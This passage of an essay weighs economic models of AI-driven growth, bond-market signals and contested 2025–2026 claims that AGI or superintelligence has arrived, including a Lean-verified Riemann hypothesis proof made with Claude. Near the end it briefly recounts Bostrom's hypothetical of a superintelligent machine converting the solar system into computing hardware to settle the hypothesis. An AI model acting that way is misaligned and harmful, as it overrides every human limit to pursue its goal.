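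Other economists have used similar methods with different inputs. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collects several of their estimates. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate that AI will add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth, and the OECD estimates 0.4 to 1.3 in the countries most exposed to AI. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines Acemoglu's framework with an adoption timetable based on earlier technologies and estimates a gain of 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. The highest of these annual figures is almost twenty times Acemoglu's. The framework therefore leaves the size of the effect largely unsettled, because the estimate depends on how many tasks one thinks AI will take over and how soon.

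Acemoglu's estimate depends heavily on the share of tasks that AI does. Even if AI did his 4.6% of tasks at no cost, the formula would give a gain of only 4.6%. His result is a useful check on claims that the chatbots of the early 2020s would transform the economy by the early 2030s, but it is hardly evidence about AGI, which by definition could do most cognitive tasks. We can't simply put a larger share of tasks into the formula, because Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes. It uses each task's present share of costs, and those shares would change a great deal if AI made most tasks nearly free.

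### Most tasks and all tasks

For large changes we need to know how far more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. When it is zero, tasks are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless. When it is very high, any task can stand in for any other. At an elasticity of 0.5, output is

Y = 1 / (average of 1/x over all tasks)

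where x is how much of each task gets done, compared with today. If nothing changes, every x is 1 and so is Y. Now suppose that AI does 90% of tasks in unlimited quantities, while the other 10% stay as they are. For the automated tasks 1/x falls to zero, so the average is 0.1 and output rises to ten times its present level. It can't rise any further. A hospital with unlimited free diagnosis would still have only so many nurses.

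The tenfold limit assumes that the people and equipment freed from the automated tasks do nothing useful afterwards. If they all moved to the remaining tenth of tasks, ten times as much of that work would get done and output would rise a hundredfold, the figure Erdil and Besiroglu give. The table shows both limits for other shares of tasks automated.

| Share of tasks automated | Limit on output if nobody moves | Limit on output if everybody moves |
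|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | none | none |

The actual outcome would fall between the two columns, since an accountant who loses their job can become a carer in months but needs many years to become a surgeon.

In the model, automating the first half of all tasks can at most quadruple output, whereas going from 99% to 100% removes the limit altogether. Automating most tasks therefore has a very different economic significance from automating all of them. A system that took over 51% of tasks would satisfy a literal reading of "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter, but the limit on output would be between two and about four times its present level. The world economy already doubles every 23 years. High-level machine intelligence covers every task, so the model sets no limit on output in that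 case.

Practical limits would still apply. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers. If AI only ever supplied nine times as much work as people and their equipment do now, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

The results are also sensitive to the elasticity. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour in the American economy range from 0.45 to 0.87. If the elasticity between tasks were a third and people still did a quarter of tasks, output could grow to at most two to eight times its present level, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this could well prevent explosive growth. They think such a low elasticity is unlikely given the published range. But those estimates describe how firms have substituted machines for workers in the past. The argument depends on how well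 the tasks AI can do will substitute for the tasks it can't, which nobody has measured.

The speed of automation matters as well as the limit. A tenfold rise in output is explosive growth only if it takes less than about nine years, and a hundredfold rise only if it takes less than about eighteen. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think people can identify AGI only in retrospect, expect a much slower process. They argue in AI Snake Oil that the weakest sector of the economy will hold back the rest, and that people who hope for a boom from easier scientific discoveries are wrong to think that science is limited by the production of new findings. Laws and institutions already block simple kinds of growth, such as building more public infrastructure.

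### Electric motors and pull requests

The process can take decades. The best-known past case is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. By 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and it took about two more decades for them to reach half. In steam-driven factories, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to each machine. Owners at first just replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came in the 1920s, when firms gave each machine its own motor. They could then put up single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Few owners would scrap a sound factory to do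 this, so much of the change waited until old plants wore out.

Reorganisation of this kind can lower measured productivity before raising it. Suppose a firm of a hundred people takes ten of them off their usual work for two years to redesign its procedures around AI. The firm sells about 10% less with the same number of staff, so its measured productivity falls, although the ten are building something valuable. Once the new procedures are working, output rises and measured productivity jumps. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) called this pattern *The Productivity J-Curve*. They estimated that counting such hidden investment in computer hardware and software would have put American productivity 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017. Any disappointing figure could be excused this way, so the explanation is credible only if productivity does later rise and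 there is separate evidence that firms are reorganising.

One would expect AI to raise output first in software, and the evidence there is already quite good. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues found that pull requests (proposed changes to a program) were at 2.09 times their baseline. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

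A bottleneck would produce just these numbers. Suppose that writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and that the rest consists of deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the work per release falls to

0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 = 0.77

of what it was, and the same team can make 30% more releases. The 36% is chosen to fit, so this doesn't prove that a bottleneck is the cause. Programmers might also be splitting the same work into smaller pieces, or releasing things that hardly anybody wants. But it does show that a very large gain on one task and a small gain in the final product are compatible. Anyone who forecasts economic effects from the amount of code that AI writes will forecast far too much, at least until AI takes over the other 64%.

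The evidence from the labour market is harder to interpret. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to others. Their August 2026 update put the gap at 19%. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but according to Karger and colleagues it was not strongly linked to whether a firm had adopted AI, so something else may be causing at least part of it. American wages in highly exposed sectors have not fallen, and the overall mix of occupations has changed little.

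So far, AI has had visible effects on particular tasks and perhaps on particular groups of workers, but no clear effect on the whole economy. The lack of a clear effect, which sceptics often cite as evidence against AI's economic importance, is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models of explosive growth also predict small effects at first. Suppose, using the formula for an elasticity of 0.5, that AI automates a further 1% of tasks each year and no workers move between tasks. Output grows by 1% in the first year, by 2% in the fifty-first, when half the tasks are already automated, and by 11% in the ninety-first, and it doubles in the ninety-ninth. An economist with the first fifty years of data would see no sign of the later acceleration. The pace is arbitrary. If AI automated 5% of tasks a year, the process would take twenty years, but the gains would still come mostly at the end.

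The small effects seen so far are weak evidence about whether AI's effects will stay modest or become large later, because both views predict them. They do count against the claim that full automation is already under way. The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth in American data up to 2014, such as a rising share of income going to owners of capital. Five of his seven tests pointed away from explosive growth, and the other two implied that it would arrive around 2100 if the trends continued. Davidson took this as a reason to doubt explosive growth before about 2040, but not later in the century. The data end before the first large language models, so repeating the tests on the years since 2022 would be more informative than another year's figure for total output.

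### What economists expect if AI advances rapidly

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked economists and others to forecast the American economy under scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public as participants.

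In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, manages a business as well as a capable chief executive, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory. These capabilities count only if they are as cheap and reliable as people are now. Economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14%. If it happened, their median forecast was for the economy to be growing 3.5% a year in 2050, compared with 2.5% in their unconditional forecast. They expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work, down from about 62%, and attributed roughly half of the fall, or some 10 million jobs, to AI.

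These forecasts are much lower than the models suggest. Suppose that rapid progress meant AI could do 90% of tasks without limit, that nobody moved to other work, and that firms took twenty years to adopt it. The tenfold rise in output would then require growth of about 12% a year. Economists who forecast 3.5% must think that firms will leave much of AI's ability unused for decades, or that people will keep doing far more than a tenth of the work. Their written reasons included both, along with shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and political conflict. Some may also have found the scenario too fantastic to accept fully, and added only a little to their ordinary forecast.

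Several economists pointed out that no developed economy has sustained growth of 10% or more. Davidson answers that the same reasoning would have failed before, since growth of 3% was once equally unprecedented. He is right that such reasoning can't rule out a change, but anyone who relied on it every year since 1900 would have been right about the leading economies, so it deserves some weight.

The economists were uncertain, with an 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth in the rapid scenario. That range leaves some probability for growth above 7%, but doesn't show how it is divided between, say, 8% and 30%. Karger and colleagues also found that most of the experts' disagreement about 2050 came from different beliefs about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less from different beliefs about how soon such AI would arrive. If that is right, even knowing the exact arrival date would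 leave most of the dispute about effects unresolved.

Growth of 3.5% wouldn't show that AI was unimportant, either. The United States last grew faster than that over a ten-year period between 1992 and 2001, which isn't regarded as a change on the scale of the invention of agriculture. Yet annual growth in the industrial revolution averaged less than 3%, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, and it changed the world because it lasted so long. An extra percentage point of growth a year makes the economy about 25% larger by 2050 than it would otherwise be, and 2.6 times as large after a century.

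### What bond prices imply

Many investors would profit from foreseeing a transformation, so *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, looks for signs of one in real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill them have no reason to save. Either expectation should raise real rates, because savers would demand a higher return. In early 2023 the real yield on thirty-year American government bonds was only about 1.5%. Chow and his colleagues concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, within the next few decades.

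A small calculation shows how much this test can detect. Suppose that a bond pays one dollar, adjusted for inflation, in thirty years. If AI has by then made its owner enormously rich, or killed her, the dollar is worth almost nothing to her. A probability p of either outcome therefore works like a probability p that the bond won't pay, and to compensate for it the annual yield has to rise by

−ln(1 − p) / 30

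For a probability of 50%, the rise is 2.3 percentage points. If the yield is 1.5%, it would have been minus 0.8% without that rise, which is hard to believe, although long-term real yields did fall below zero in 2021. But for a probability of 10%, the rise is only 0.35 points, and yields often move that much within a few months because of inflation or government borrowing. The test is therefore good evidence that investors in 2023 thought transformation by the early 2050s was less than 50% likely, but it can't show that they ruled it out.

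Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi avoided part of this problem in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by examining how yields changed around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. On the usual theory, this means investors lowered their growth forecasts or came to see extreme outcomes as less likely. That is an odd response to news of better AI, unless investors had expected the new models to be even better. The study covered few releases, and other news reached the markets in the same weeks.

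Both tests make the simplifying assumption that everyone shares in the gains. If workers expected AI to enrich company owners and take away their wages, many would save more, and real interest rates could fall even though people foresaw a transformation. Others might save to own shares or land when the boom came. Investors who are sure the market is wrong can't easily correct it, because to profit they have to borrow for the long term and wait, perhaps for decades. If they are right, their profits would come when the money is of little or no use to them, because everyone is either rich or dead.

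Sarma and colleagues count companies' heavy spending on chips and data centres among the more informative signals, because the investors stand to lose their money. But this spending doesn't necessarily mean that investors expect economic growth of 30%, or even 4%, since a data centre can repay them by taking over a profitable share of office work.

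## Claims that AGI or superintelligence has already arrived

Since 2025, prominent people have announced several times that AGI or superintelligence has arrived, and each time others with much the same evidence have contradicted them. The two sides seldom disagreed about what the systems had done. The arrival of AGI therefore seems harder to observe than a nuclear explosion, which informed people would soon agree had happened.

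### From o3 to GPT-6 Astra

In April 2025, Tyler Cowen called OpenAI's o3 model AGI and wondered whether people should remember its release date, 16 April, as AGI day. His evidence was his own use of the model. He invited readers to ask it lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He didn't expect share prices to move much, because he thought people would take a long time to learn to use o3 properly. That left doubters who were unimpressed by its answers with no other evidence to examine.

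Four months earlier, Chollet had suggested a stricter criterion: AGI will be here when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The released version of o3 clearly wasn't AGI by this criterion, because it scored under 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which members of the public could solve. Cowen and Chollet could have agreed about every answer o3 gave and still disagreed about whether it was AGI.

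OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He cautiously predicted that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote more bluntly that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, test or threshold.

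Two Australian specialists rejected the claim. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, said he would eat his hat if people couldn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This prediction is testable and close to Chollet's criterion, though Walsh didn't give an example of such a task. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, said that Astra had not achieved AGI on the public evidence because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. But without a stable definition, nobody can establish that Astra isn't AGI either.

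### Two scores on one test

Brockman's best evidence was ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's test. It puts an AI agent in a series of unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. The agent has to explore, work out the goal and how the environment responds, and plan its actions. People can solve all the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%.

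Astra scored 62.7% in one of the foundation's trials and 99.9% in another. The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the model the environment and carries out the actions it chooses. The foundation got the lower score with a standard harness that works the same way for every company's model, and the higher one with an adapter that preserves the reasoning state of OpenAI's model from one request to the next.

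The lower score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because they were tested under the same conditions. The higher score is probably a better guide to what Astra can do with the support its maker designed for it. A person playing an unfamiliar game remembers what she was thinking a moment ago, so it is reasonable to let the model do the same. But someone who had bet that a model would pass 90% by the end of 2026 could win or lose with the same model, depending on which harness the bet specified.

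The foundation also found that Astra needed fewer actions than its median human baseline on 96% of levels. It called Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Walsh explained that the test measures fluid intelligence and the ability to adapt efficiently, which are only part of human intelligence. On Chollet's criterion, a perfect score isn't enough to establish AGI either, because the designers first have to try to write new puzzles that are easy for people and hard for Astra. If they succeed, Astra wasn't AGI, but if they keep failing, the case for AGI grows gradually, without a clear date of arrival.

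### Comparing Astra with the other tests

The AGI Society, which runs an annual AGI research conference, compared Astra against a long list of proposed tests and concluded that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. The proposals include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and the coffee test of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Nils Nilsson's employment test requires a machine to do the jobs that people are paid for. For the imitation game, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several of the abilities that the other tests require.

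Astra's test results were very uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath problems and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived can each cite an accurate figure that supports their view, because no one has settled how much weight each test should have.

The list also includes one test with an explicit pass mark. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, drew up ten varied tasks for a bet on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed that a system able to do at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. It is a good sign that they could agree on a pass mark in advance despite expecting different outcomes. But the tasks include writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer prize, and people could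 argue for a long time about whether a book meets that standard.

The scoring scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues is more systematic and weights ten abilities equally. GPT-5 scored 57% overall but got nothing for storing new memories, so it earned 57 of the 90 points available for the other nine abilities, or 63%. A later model that was perfect at those nine and still couldn't store memories would score 90%. It would be like a brilliant employee who forgets each day's work overnight, even though its score would look close to AGI.

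The total can therefore mislead, but the separate scores can help settle an argument about a particular model. If Brockman and Walsh both filled in the ten scores for Astra, they could see whether they disagreed about what it can do or about how much a missing ability matters. More testing could resolve only the first disagreement.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Many mathematicians regarded it as the most important unsolved problem in their subject. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is

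ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians extend to all complex numbers except 1. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the function is zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. The position of the zeros controls how evenly the prime numbers are spread. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if Riemann was right, a standard formula for estimating that number can't be wrong by more than about 1.1 million.

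Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code rather than an ordinary paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows logically from the axioms and what has already been proved, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

A proof can pass this check without proving the Riemann hypothesis, because someone may have written down the wrong statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described how they had already added a correct statement to Mathlib, the library of mathematics that Lean users build together. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. (They had to exclude 1 because the zeta function has no value there,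 but Lean assigns it one.) In December 2025, members of the Lean community (2025) were also discussing how to specify famous theorems and check claimed proofs of them, so that the tools would be ready when needed.

The day after Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the Mathlib Initiative and the organisation that develops Lean declared that both the statement and the proof were correct. Volunteers had run several independently written checkers on an inert copy of the proof, so that no malicious code in the original files could interfere, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false argument.

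Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the most detailed public account of such a check. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, took the following steps with the published files:

1. He compared the five theorems with the ordinary mathematical statements of the hypothesis and its generalised form, and scanned all 175,187 files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption.
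2. He compiled every file and listed the axioms on which the theorems depend. There were only the three that Lean users normally accept.
3. He ran every file through Lean's kernel again.
4. He had a second kernel, which other programmers had written independently, check the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems need. It found no errors.

Rubinstein used Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code, to run the checks, but the kernels did the checking, and he published his scripts so that anyone could repeat it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked the proof separately. On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic and his colleagues published a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed similar tests. The proof is now very unlikely to be wrong.

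### What nobody has yet explained

Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He first said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but later called the number a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at 60,000 pages.

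Rubinstein has written a guide in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from three AI systems. The 265-page second draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, but reduces that inequality to thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two complete expositions of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI did much of the work on both, and at the start of December no independent mathematician had fully reviewed either.

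Many mathematicians were unhappy about this. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that science is about asking "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer that at all. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects these reactions. These critics objected to how Alpöge had released the proof and to what it failed to explain, but they didn't argue that the theorem was still unproved. The critics of Astra, in contrast, denied that what Brockman announced had happened.

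Official recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof, but its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians, and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. By early December the institute hadn't decided whether a proof that relied so heavily on Claude could win the prize. "The rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era," its president, Martin Bridson, said in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

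Within mathematics, the proof is a good example of a milestone. People could observe that somebody had reached it, and it changed the field at once, because hundreds of results that had assumed the hypothesis no longer depended on an assumption. Before the checks were complete, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* that the proof would be "clearly a historic milestone" if it held up. He could judge this without waiting for later generations because the problem's importance was already well established. AGI is harder to recognise as a milestone, because it has no agreed statement to meet and no proof-checking kernel to confirm that it has been met.

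### From a theorem to superintelligence

Two days after the announcement, Elon Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* quotes the post. He was replying to a joke about the Riemann hypothesis. According to El Cronista, he didn't say which model he meant or give specific evidence.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, regards proving the Riemann hypothesis as the hardest intellectual feat in history, harder than designing the atomic bomb. He argues that if AI can do that, it has enough raw intelligence for easier things, such as automating AI research, but still lacks specialised knowledge, context and practical experience.

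This assumes that intellectual tasks form a single scale, so that anyone who can do the hardest can do the rest, but they don't, even for people. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers in your head is much harder than noticing that a friend is upset, yet a pocket calculator can do only the multiplication. If a job consists mostly of the context and experience that a system lacks, the system is not yet superhuman at that job, whatever we call the missing part.

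Yann LeCun replied to Musk that there is still no car that can drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and that no robot comes close to what an untrained eight-year-old can do. He called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also quotes replies to LeCun. One person pointed out that the 17-year-old had been learning about the world for 17 years, and another that driverless cars were already carrying paying passengers.

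LeCun's examples refute the claim that AI is better than people at everything. But the usual definition of superintelligence covers only *cognitive* domains, and Musk's defenders could say that driving and housework are mainly physical. They would have a harder time dismissing the useless AI evaluations that leading models designed for METR, because designing evaluations is a purely cognitive task. However, METR may not have tested the internal version of Claude that Alpöge used.

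The proof is also the joint work of a person and an AI. Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler case that he understood, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared them to "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". Alessandro Maria Masullo has spent more than a decade on a separate, human proof, though thezvi notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that, by Masullo's own account, the 940-page manuscript is far from ready. If it turns out to be right, proving the hypothesis was within the reach of at least one person. But Alpöge's own timeline of his work with Claude covers only about six weeks, from early October to mid-November, which is extraordinarily fast for this field.

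Hardly anyone had expected the proof so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 35 days earlier, and Metaculus forecasters were at 2035 the week before. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Institute's problems by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. All of these people should now expect faster progress in mathematics. But the proof gives them almost no reason to think that Claude is a superintelligence, superhuman at nearly everything, rather than a system that is superhuman at mathematics and perhaps programming but uneven elsewhere, because the proof would be about equally likely in either case.

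Mathematics may also suit AI unusually well, because Lean can reject every wrong answer. Suppose a model finds a valid argument for a difficult step once in a thousand attempts. In 5,000 attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one, and Lean will identify it. A model that designed school curricula with the same success rate would produce thousands of bad designs, and somebody would have to find the good ones.

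Yudkowsky accepts this point and is still alarmed. He expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and thinks this includes making better AI. His argument is much better than Musk's because he explains why success in mathematics should spread, and how far. In practice, the spread depends on how much time and computing the tests take. A computer can check one step of a proof quickly, but to find out whether a new training method works, a company may have to train a large model for weeks.

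### A contract that depended on AGI

For several years, a commercial agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI depended on whether AGI had arrived. Microsoft, which first invested in OpenAI in 2019, had a licence to its technology that excluded AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI, so it could deny Microsoft, the company's largest investor, access to OpenAI's newest systems by declaring that they were AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to define AGI loosely and Microsoft a reason to insist on a strict definition.

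The reported test of $100 billion in profits would have been much easier to apply than a judgement about intelligence, since accountants can count profits, but it would not have measured intelligence. A company could earn that much from a system that is good at only a few valuable things, and a system as capable as any person might earn little if competitors sold something similar.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new agreement. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. OpenAI would keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to confidential research methods until that verification or until 2030, whichever came first.

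A panel reduces the conflict of interest, because neither company makes the final decision. But the announcement didn't include the panel's members or the definition they would use. If the members had been Cowen, Chollet, Walsh and Johnson, they would have voted differently from one another on the same evidence, and the result would have depended mostly on who had chosen them.

The companies reportedly removed the clause in April 2026. If so, Brockman's statements in September no longer affected the partnership, and he could call Astra AGI without the two companies having to agree that it was. A fixed date such as 2030 works better in a contract than the arrival of AGI, because both sides can tell when the date has come.

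### Who gains from saying yes or no

People who announce that AGI or superintelligence has arrived often profit when others believe them. Brockman's company sells Astra, and Huang's sells the chips that OpenAI and its competitors need. Musk owns an AI company too. In May 2024, about when it raised $6 billion, he had already said that AGI was less than a year away, according to Futurism's *Elon Musk Got Destroyed After Accusing Top AI Scientist of "Going Soft"*.

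Wang's interest is less obvious, because the proof was a rival's success. But he runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, whose models trail its competitors', according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. If superintelligence is arriving, his lab's work looks more urgent and its budget is easier to defend. He also used the occasion to call for more safety work, which suggests that selling Meta's products wasn't his only aim.

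People who deny that AGI or superintelligence has arrived also have interests in the question. LeCun's start-up is developing an alternative to large language models, and the company would be harder to finance if those models had already led to superintelligence. Marcus has a bet and a reputation at stake. OpenAI can also have reasons to deny that AGI is close, because its charter promises to stop competing with a careful, well-intentioned rival that is about to build AGI first. Sam Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast at around the time OpenAI's president was announcing the AGI era.

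A claim can be uninformative, even if it's true, when the person making it has an interest in it. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip seller would call an impressive new model AGI 90% of the time if it were AGI, and 60% of the time if it weren't. His announcement then has a Bayes factor of 1.5, which would raise a 20% probability that the model is AGI only to 27%. The same reasoning applies to a critic who would deny that a model was AGI whatever it could do. We learn more from people who make claims they would rather not make. Mathematicians who resented how Alpöge released his proof still didn't dispute the checkers' verdict, which is better evidence than praise from Anthropic.

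Alpöge's case also shows that suspicions of hype can be mistaken. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, and Alpöge announced the proof the next day. Mint reports that he had the proof by 15 November and asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce it. A company that wanted the proof to raise its share price at the sale would have published it beforehand. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and rejected a cynical reading of it. The announcement may still have influenced investors who bought shares on the 20th.

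### Would sharper milestones help?

Some writers on AI risk want to replace AGI with milestones that are harder to dispute. One proposal is a self-sufficient AI population, a group of AI systems and robots that could maintain itself and grow if all humans disappeared. It would have to generate electricity, mine minerals, make chips and repair its own factories. Applying this test doesn't require choosing which humans to compare the systems with or deciding whether the systems really understand anything. A system that excels at mathematics but can't repair a power line clearly doesn't qualify.

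The definition is precise, but nobody will test it directly by removing all the people. Observers would have to judge from partial trials, such as a chip factory that runs for a year with no human staff or suppliers. They could disagree about how much a successful year shows, because a society also has to cope with rare disasters. The milestone would probably also come late, since AI could transform office work, scientific research or warfare long before it could sustain itself without people. A government that waited for self-sufficiency before acting might find that most of the changes it cared about had already happened.

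LeCun's example of the self-driving car has a different weakness. Full autonomy means driving in *all* conditions, and no finite number of successful trips can establish that. If a fleet completes a million trips without a failure, we can be about 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than three trips in a million. Chollet's criterion has the same weakness, because failing to find an easy task that defeats AI doesn't prove that none exists. Such milestones become usable when somebody replaces "all" with a numerical threshold, such as fewer serious crashes per million miles than careful human drivers have on the same roads.

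A proof of the Riemann hypothesis was about as clear as a milestone can be, and Yudkowsky says that people had named it in advance as the warning sign for dangerously advanced AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined a machine, already superintelligent, that is given the goal of settling the hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it. Bostrom wasn't proposing that we treat a proof as evidence of superintelligence, and neither Musk nor LeCun had agreed beforehand on what a proof would mean. So although people recognised the proof within a day, they disagreed about superintelligence the next day.

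A more precise milestone would settle more if people also wrote down what they would conclude from it. Before the next such test, a believer and a sceptic could each estimate the probability of some wider claim, such as that AI will do most of a hospital administrator's work within three years, and say how they would revise that estimate if AI passed or failed. If neither estimate would change much, the test is a poor milestone for that claim, even if passing it would be impressive.

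## The costs of celebrating or dismissing too early

A government can't wait for Musk and LeCun to agree about superintelligence before it decides what to spend on safeguards, schools and power stations. Whatever it decides, it risks either premature celebration, which means acting as though a turning point had come when it hasn't, or premature dismissal, which means ignoring one that is coming or has already come. Both errors have happened with other technologies, though it is often hard to show that the error caused the damage that followed.

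### What premature celebration has cost

Fleischmann and Pons's announcement of cold fusion in March 1989 plainly led to a small misdirected investment. Two weeks later, the Utah legislature met in special session and set aside $5 million for cold fusion research. The National Cold Fusion Institute opened that summer and closed in 1991 without having shown that the effect existed.

Larger losses are harder to trace to a single mistake. In the late 1990s, telecoms executives repeatedly claimed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it was roughly doubling each year. Companies laid far more optical fibre than they could use, and several went bankrupt. The false figure surely contributed to the overbuilding, but so did cheap capital and fraud, and nobody knows how much less fibre companies would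 have laid without the false figure. Much of the fibre later carried video, so investors lost more than society did.

One well-documented case of hasty adoption comes from medicine. IBM's Watson program won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston soon began using it to build a system to advise cancer doctors. By 2016 the hospital had spent $62 million, and the system was still not in clinical use. University of Texas auditors criticised how the hospital had awarded and paid for the contracts, but gave no opinion on the technology. The hospital would probably have spent less if it had expected less of Watson, though poor management could have wasted money on any software.

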